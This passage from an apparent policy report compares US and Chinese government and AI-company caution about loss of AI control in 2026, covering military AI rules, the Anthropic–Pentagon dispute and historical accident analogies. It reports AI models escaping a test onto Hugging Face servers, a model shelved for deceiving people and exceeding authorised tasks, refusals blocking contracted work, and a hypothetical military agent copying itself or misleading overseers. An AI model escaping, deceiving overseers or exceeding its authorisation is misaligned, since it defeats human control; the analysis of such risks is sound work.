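Other parts of the US government have asked for more control over AI, usually so that the military can use more of it. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It therefore recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and resistance to attack. Someone worried about loss of control would want the same research, but the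 plan's stated reason for it is that the military can't rely on the technology, so success would lead to wider use.

In the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than any that exists today, including artificial general intelligence, and to plan for the adoption, oversight and risks of such AI. Lawmakers evidently took the possibility of such AI seriously, but the committee may not be able to stop a project it considers dangerous.

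The strongest language comes from Trump himself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Unlike most Chinese documents that use the word "controllable", it includes definitions:

- Steerability means being able to shape how a system works internally so that it pursues the objectives it is given.
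- Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment. So five months after Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept imperfect alignment, the president required something very like alignment and told agencies to prioritize research on it. It is unclear what Hegseth meant by the term.

Trump's memorandum does little to slow adoption, however. It tells agencies to provide the most advanced models "without delay", and gives them 120 days both to speed up their purchasing and to submit standard methods for testing AI. Hegseth's rule about using models within 30 days of release was already five months old by then. The White House also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or modify it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier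 that changes its mind during a war, but a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would need the government's approval to fix or withdraw it.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, but no update was publicly known by early December. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. The memorandum says the update should make AI "respect the chain of command", and Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe it as placing accountability with military commanders instead of outside regulators. Commanders know how to deal with soldiers who disobey, but making commanders responsible for an AI model does not give them a way to find out what it is doing.

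The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer rules in its draft of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or shut them down
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give operators enough monitoring data
- keep records of how they selected targets.

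The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would write the directive's review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. These provisions are useful and got through committee with Republican support. However, the same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and relies on the testing office that would lose two-thirds of its funding. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had passed only in committee.

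### What Chinese military writers say

Some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army expect combat to become too fast for human minds to keep up, as the analyst Elsa Kania described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). If they are right, an army that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't.

Others doubt that the technology is ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found concerns that the PLA lacked the data, sensors and networks that military AI needs, and that the systems weren't trustworthy enough. The articles predate today's AI agents, and published concerns don't show that the PLA would delay a weapon. But they show that Chinese officers and researchers were discussing untrustworthy AI as a military problem, separately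 from the party's concern with censorship.

The PLA's politics could make it more or less willing to accept risk. The PLA serves the Communist Party, and political officers share authority with its commanders. It has reason to be cautious because a weapon that acted outside its orders would be a political problem as well as a malfunction. But Xi has removed many senior generals since 2023, and his distrust of officers may give him a reason to prefer machines.

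China's diplomats have come closer than the Pentagon's directive to describing loss of control. In UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, they said they were concerned about weapons that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that keeps learning and can't be stopped is close to the scenario in China's later AI safety frameworks. But few armies would want a weapon they couldn't turn off, so a ban that covered only weapons with all five features would barely constrain the PLA. It could still build autonomous weapons that an operator can turn off.

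### The promises of 2024 and 2026

The leaders of the United States and China have twice agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons in 2022.

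The Lima statement is fairly clear that a person has to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. But it doesn't cover whether AI may detect an incoming attack, recommend a response or choose the targets, so a president could make the final decision based entirely on information from AI. The Senate's draft defence act has the same gap. It would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but the Arms Control Association notes that it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

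The American commitment has also become less explicit since then. Guidance that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded both documents, and its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, the two governments' statement in Lima still stands, but it isn't a treaty.

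Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that a human has to be involved before anyone launches a "major military operation".

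These are very different rules. Letting a drone pick out and destroy a truck would break the broadest version, but probably not the others. Under the narrowest version, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave every attack that day to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "in control", since a person who is merely notified is arguably involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

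Bessent's account comes from one official on one side, so it is weak evidence of what either leader is willing to give up. He said that competition in AI would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead. Ten days later, the leaders of the new drone command sent out their deadlines. The agreement Bessent described would not require them to slow down, and the United States was already complying with it on the natural reading of Directive 3000.09.

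The agreement could still be useful. Two governments that accept the principle can then discuss what "major" means, or warn each other when a drone has malfunctioned. That might prevent a war neither wanted, like the one Chin and colleagues imagine starting from a faulty border system.

### Can a human in the loop stop a model from escaping?

Suppose a defence ministry runs a general-purpose model as an agent on its networks, and the model has learned a goal nobody intended. Rules about human judgment over weapons would do little to stop it from escaping. To copy itself to another server, it would need passwords, computing power and a network connection, but not authority to use weapons. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test in July 2026, they got into Hugging Face's servers. A military agent that did the same would be using cyber capabilities, which the directive's review process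 doesn't cover.

The model could also cause harm by misleading the people who are supposed to check it. An officer who approves an attack relies on a description of the target, which the AI may have written. If the description is false, the officer's approval is not a safeguard. The problem gets worse as the number of decisions grows. An officer who has to review 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, so a human could approve every attack and still have little time to notice errors.

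Requiring human approval limits what an escaped model could do with a military's own weapons, if the approval runs through equipment the model can't reach. This is most valuable for nuclear weapons, because a single wrong decision could kill millions of people. The requirement also keeps people in the armed forces who can refuse an order, which protects against coups as well as AI. So the pledges address one of the worst possible consequences of losing control of AI, but not how control would be lost.

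To prevent an escape, a military would have to restrict what the model can reach, record what it does, test it for deception before connecting it to anything important, and be able to cut it off from outside. The Senate's draft and Trump's definition of controllability include some of these measures, but they take time to carry out. They also matter for systems that nobody thinks of as weapons. An agent that orders spare parts may have access to more of the military's computers than any armed drone, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to it.

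## Who asked for more caution when governments and AI companies disagreed in 2026?

Governments and companies usually face different decisions about AI, so it is hard to say which is more cautious. In 2026, though, they sometimes had to answer the same question. AI companies asked for more caution than the US government did in February, in a dispute about military use, and again in September, when the heads of rival companies called for slower development. In June the government was the more cautious side, and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. Only the September disagreement was mainly about loss of control.

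### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The terms for military use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

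That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then required a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the Barrier Removal Board. Amodei's case was largely technical. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user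 intended. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

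Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told defence contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. The company estimated these penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

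### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin suspended the penalties in the spring and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied the law on supply chain risks. She also found the stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract, and by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

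The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, under a 2018 supply chain law. It upheld the label by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling was still in effect at the time, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

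On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

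Both sides of the dispute were divided. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, and so did a group of former military service secretaries and retired senior officers.

### The department's case

The department's best argument is about accountability, and it holds however reliable Claude is. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can remove the head of a private company. If every supplier could rule out lawful operations, military plans would depend on what a few executives found acceptable at the time. A commander facing incoming missiles would not want to phone a company for an exception to one of its limits, but Michael says that Anthropic suggested this arrangement in December 2025.

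Amodei partly agreed, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Judge Gregory Katsas went further in the appeals court's majority opinion, writing that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

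This is a good reason not to let a company approve individual operations, but a weaker reason to punish a company for limits it stated before anyone signed. The department could have bought a different model, as both Lin and Amodei said. In her dissent from Katsas's opinion, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the 2018 law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

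The argument is also only about who should set the limits, not how strict they should be. An elected government could have written Anthropic's two limits into law. But the main American limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could therefore loosen those limits without asking the company or Congress.

### OpenAI's contract

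On 27 February, the day of the penalties, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the wording and claims that the agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
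|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy with a list of prohibited uses | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct them by itself where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Enforcement | Contract only; the company can't see or change what the model does | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, and has cleared staff involved |

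The clause on weapons prohibits very little, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI relies more on running its models only in the cloud, since a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That would rule out a drone that has to operate on its own after losing its link, but not obviously a model in a data centre that picks targets for drones whose links still work.

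OpenAI and the department added the wording on surveillance on 2 March. It covers only intentional surveillance, but one of Amodei's worries was that Claude would collect more than anyone had asked it to. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had called OpenAI's claims about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof of them. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so outsiders can't tell how much the unpublished parts add.

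On paper, though, OpenAI got more technical control than Anthropic ever had. It can update its filters whenever it likes and check for itself whether the military is crossing its limits. These powers are hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, which says no company should be able to disable or significantly modify a military AI system without the government's approval. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's contract has changed as a result.

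### Was the quarrel about loss of control?

The dispute was mostly about use, reliability and who decides. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has made a terrible error, but if its operators can ground it afterwards, it isn't out of human control in the International AI Safety Report's sense. Mass surveillance is even further from loss of control, since it worries people most when the AI does exactly what officials want.

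Neither of Anthropic's limits would have done much to stop a model from escaping. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations. A model with hacking tools and access to military networks is much closer to the escape scenario than one that guides a drone. If loss of control had been Anthropic's main concern in these negotiations, it would probably have argued hardest about cyber operations.

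The department was also worried about control, specifically its control over its supplier. In the memo that justified the penalties, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had this access.

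Katsas meant a different kind of interference, which Anthropic could carry out before delivery. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and the appeals court noted that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a future version to refuse work that the contract allowed. That fear is more plausible than remote sabotage, but it applies at least as much to OpenAI, which trains its own models and can also change its filters while the military is using them. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI accepted that the law and the department's own policies would define most of the limits.

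Some language on the government's side does sound like concern about AI itself. Michael described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. At a hearing in May, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They are right that nobody can fully predict these models. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models, and it kept buying the others. If unpredictability was the problem, the obvious response was to keep such models away from autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had asked.

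The dispute does matter indirectly for loss of control. Anthropic told its government customer that a product wasn't reliable enough for a particular job, and the government responded by trying to shut the company out of a large part of the American economy. Other companies now have a reason to keep quiet if they find signs of deception in a military model. If the state had owned Anthropic, nobody with the power to refuse would have objected in public.

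### The calls for a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period, even if it meant less growth.

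This time the subject was loss of control, or something close to it. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that his complaint was about the race to develop self-improving models. Amodei wrote that AI had great benefits but that fully addressing its risks required "even more prudence".

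Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and described the people raising concerns as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said the warnings were about "things that won't happen" and pointed to America's lead over China.

In the worked example's terms, Trump's first reason is a low estimate of $p_1$, the chance of losing control by going fast, and his second is a high $E$, how bad a rival's win would be. Either can be enough to make a government go fast, so his answer shows that he considers losing control unlikely, but not that he would mind it less than Amodei would. In practice, considering it unlikely and minding it less lead to the same decision. His answer is also consistent with the memorandum he signed in June, which told agencies to buy AI that is steerable and controllable,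 because a president can want controllable AI without believing that it might escape control.

China also rejected the idea. Its foreign ministry and state media attacked the call as fearmongering or a Cold War tactic, less than two months after Xi had said that AI must always remain under human control. Chinese officials had reasons to distrust Amodei, even though an American slowdown should have suited China. In February, he had written in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that he believed in using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". An official who had read that might well assume that any limits he proposed were meant to keep China behind. The reaction is therefore better evidence of distrust than of indifference to the risk.

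In September, several companies asked to slow down because of the danger, and the two most important governments said no. This seems to be the clearest comparison available, but asking required little of the companies. The chief executives said they would slow down if others did too, and only a government could have made every American company do so. Trump was therefore turning down something he would have had to carry out. If he had agreed, the chief executives would have had to show that they meant it.

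By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) had reported that the companies were also split over whether to coordinate a slowdown. Competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law, so the companies have a real reason to want the government involved, and a convenient excuse not to slow down if it refuses.

### The June order

Three months before Trump dismissed the warnings, his administration showed that it could restrict a leading AI company very quickly. The Commerce Department imposed controls on foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models because of the models' hacking ability. FDD reported that the controls were gone by early July.

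The order was a stronger action than any speech, because Anthropic had to comply and risked losing foreign customers. The administration was willing to hold back an American product, at least for a few weeks, during what it calls a race. But the order addressed the danger that foreigners would use the models to attack American computers. Restricting who may log in does little about a model that breaks out of its developer's own servers. The government also didn't think hacking ability made a model too dangerous for its own use. Lin cites news reports that in the spring the National Security Agency had started using Mythos, which Anthropic offered for cybersecurity work.

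The order makes it harder for the administration to excuse inaction by saying that it can't act quickly on a dangerous model or that it would never hurt a company that leads the race. The legal powers are different, since controlling who abroad may use a product is much easier than telling a company to stop training a new model. Still, the government acted within weeks against the threat from foreign hackers, while the president responded to the threat from AI itself by saying it wouldn't happen.

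### Do the companies mean it?

The best evidence that they do came from OpenAI two weeks after the September calls. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

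OpenAI had a valuable system it could have sold, but held it back because of how the system behaved. This is the strongest grade of evidence. The reason OpenAI gave was about human control over AI, not offensive content or bad publicity. No government is publicly known to have done the same with a general-purpose model, though few governments train their own and a military might keep such a decision secret.

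There are reasons to give OpenAI's delay somewhat less weight. A model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back even if it cared only about its customers. The delay was also short, with GPT-6.2 Astra coming out in November. And shelving a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, which could pose a greater risk of loss of control because the model may have access to the company's code and computers.

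On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported.

Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (strictly, word fragments) that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

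$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This seems right, because reinforcement learning can make a model much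 better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

These are still mostly statements. OpenAI gives up nothing unless its competitors sign, and Anthropic probably sacrificed little by disclosing its figures, though the disclosure is useful. The two companies were arguing about how to measure a limit, not whether to have one, which is encouraging. But a company could also prolong that argument to look cautious without slowing down.

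Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing stronger models, with no obvious slowdown two months after Amodei's essay. Google released four in the seven weeks to 18 November. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with results from the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. The model succeeded on 41.3% of them, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5.

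The continued releases don't show whether the essay was sincere. A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did would still release models if it thought that slowing down alone would only give them the lead. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Some of these models were also probably well advanced by September. But a company with no intention of slowing down would also keep releasing models, and could publish the same essay.

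People who leave the companies give better information, because they usually give up a good salary to say what they think. Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and does slow down when it needs to. Two resignations are not many for companies with thousands of staff, and the news doesn't cover employees who stay because they are satisfied with the precautions. Comparing the companies with governments on resignations would be unfair, because an officer who left a classified AI programme for the same reasons might go to prison for explaining them.

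The last reason for doubt is that a general slowdown could be good for business. The leading company would keep its lead for longer, and the largest companies can most easily afford safety rules that cost everyone the same. Companies that are behind could use the time to catch up.

A limit that binds only the company that adopts it has the opposite effect. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, it put billions of dollars at risk, and a competitor announced a contract the next day. Michael accused Anthropic of using the dispute for publicity, and the government later pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen, though Lin had suspended the penalties by then. Amodei couldn't have counted on the higher valuation or the suspension when he refused. His refusal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than anything he or his rivals wrote in September, even though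 it concerned surveillance and weapons rather than loss of control.

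## How have states handled other dangerous technologies, and what did secrecy do?

Governments have little experience handling AI that might escape control, but they have run reactors, germ laboratories and nuclear arsenals for decades. Those technologies have no goals of their own, so their history is evidence only by analogy. It is most useful for understanding the people involved, such as whether officials report bad news and whether anyone can order a halt.

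### The case against authoritarian states

Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. In Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley start from the Soviet nuclear disaster at Chernobyl and expect something similar from Chinese AI. Their argument has four steps:

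1. A government that thinks it is behind takes more risks to catch up. Drexel and Kelley expect challengers such as China to be less cautious than leaders.
2. Officials hide accidents, because reporting bad news can cost them their jobs. China covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months.
3. The public never learns how bad the accidents were, so it stays optimistic and doesn't demand safety. Nearly four in five Chinese people said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.
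4. Without that pressure, reforms are shallow and the next emergency goes badly too. China spent $850 million on public health measures to prevent another cover-up like SARS. Even so, seven million people had left Wuhan by the time it acknowledged that COVID-19 spread between humans.

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, reaches the same conclusion about China and lists loss of control among the technical problems that could lead to a catastrophe. But most of the accidents Drexel and Kelley describe are more ordinary, such as trading algorithms crashing a market. Their argument is about carelessness in general, which presumably also makes a developer more likely to lose control of an AI.

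### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 had a flaw that some Soviet engineers already knew about. Operators stop a reactor by lowering control rods into it, but the graphite ends of these rods could briefly speed up the reaction first. Engineers had seen this happen at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had also shown that reactors of this type could become unstable. According to INSAG-7, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 review, the operators at Chernobyl had not learned these lessons. They ran a test badly, and when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged.

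After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest city, and Moscow announced the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The reactor released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Foreign Affairs, and estimates of premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands. Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account that August, but they mostly blamed the operators. Once the state stopped hiding the flaw in the reactor's design, engineers modified the other reactors of the same type.

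The accident in Sverdlovsk, another Soviet city, is a closer analogy to AI escaping from a laboratory. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military facility there and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) confirmed this by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

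The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest investigation of the anthrax outbreak would have revealed that it was breaking the treaty. Similarly, if two countries agreed to pause AI development and one secretly continued, it would have to hide its accidents as well as its progress. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself, but an AI that could copy itself might keep spreading during the cover-up.

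### Is the pattern real?

Drexel and Kelley chose cases that ended badly, so their examples can't show whether authoritarian states have accidents more often than other countries. Democracies and private companies have had terrible accidents too. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in democratic India, at a plant owned by an American company's subsidiary. A private utility ran the Fukushima reactors that melted down in 2011, and a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. Some of the Chinese examples also date from when China was much poorer, and poor countries tend to have more industrial accidents whatever their form of government.

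China has also corrected some dangerous practices. The official count of deaths in its coal mines fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by 2020. Drexel and Kelley say that the government routinely falsifies death tolls, but a fall this large is probably at least partly real. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster began, China stopped approving new nuclear plants, and it didn't fully resume until late 2012. It accepted this delay for the sake of safety even though it was short of clean electricity, but it was responding to an accident that was televised around the world.

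The third step of the argument looks weaker for AI than it did in 2023. That year, Kelley said in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that relatively few people in China were warning about AI's dangers and that their influence was unclear. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift in how China's AI community discussed safety, and the Party's journal has since warned of a risk to human survival. The second step, hiding accidents, remains a serious concern. Kelley pointed out that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection, and the authorities harassed and detained doctors who warned about COVID-19.

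### Near-accidents in America's nuclear forces

The political scientist Scott Sagan found many of the same habits in the United States. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified records and interviews to test two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. High reliability theory predicts that they can be very safe if they make safety a priority, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Normal accidents theory predicts that some systems will eventually fail anyway, because they are too complex to understand fully and one failure quickly causes another. Sagan favoured normal accidents theory because he found so many close calls in America's nuclear forces, although their record of no accidental nuclear explosions had made them look like a good example of high reliability theory.

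During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, two measures meant to make the United States safer created danger instead. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

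Supporters of high reliability theory think that military discipline and constant drills prevent errors. Sagan found that they could also produce excessive loyalty, contempt for outside experts and cover-ups. People who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, a command could damage its reputation by admitting a close call, and secrecy made it easier to say nothing. In November 1979, a training scenario again appeared on American warning screens as a real attack, this time a massive one, so the military had evidently not learned enough from the first incident.

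The free press could not help with accidents it didn't know about. Much the same happened with nuclear testing. Officials told people living downwind that the fallout was harmless. *ContamiNATION* (2024), by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says the government classified evidence to the contrary. It cites a 1980 congressional report, *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs*.

America learned much faster from a civilian accident that it could not hide. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had control rooms redesigned, increased operator training and inspected plants more often, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell. In the late 1980s, its closer monitoring led to multi-year shutdowns at plants it considered unsafe. So a democracy's main advantage seems to be that outsiders can see what went wrong, and a classified programme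 loses most of that advantage.

Democracies can also abandon lessons they have learned. Undark (2026) reports that the Trump administration was dropping the principle that nuclear workers' radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. The legal limits remain, but without the precautions that the principle required, workers could receive up to five times more radiation.

### Public and private operators

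Famous accidents are a poor way to compare governments with companies, because each involves a different technology and country. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared government-owned and private American facilities that do the same job under the same law. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. They also studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for factors such as each facility's size, past violations, local income and state.

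| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any air pollution violation in a year | 9% more likely |
| Serious air pollution violation in a year | 20% more likely |
| Violations of health standards for drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fine after an air pollution violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

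The differences are fairly small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air pollution rules in a given year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility under the Clean Air Act, the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because they were then comparing very different plants. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

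The testing failures are probably the most relevant to AI. A utility can break a health standard because its river is dirty, but failing to test the water is the managers' fault. Public managers may find compliance harder because they have to ask politicians for the money, while a company can often raise its prices. Regulators also have less power over other parts of the government than over companies. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the environmental regulator could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then got an exemption from Congress. A government AI laboratory could ask for an exemption too, and might persuade Congress to discuss it in secret.

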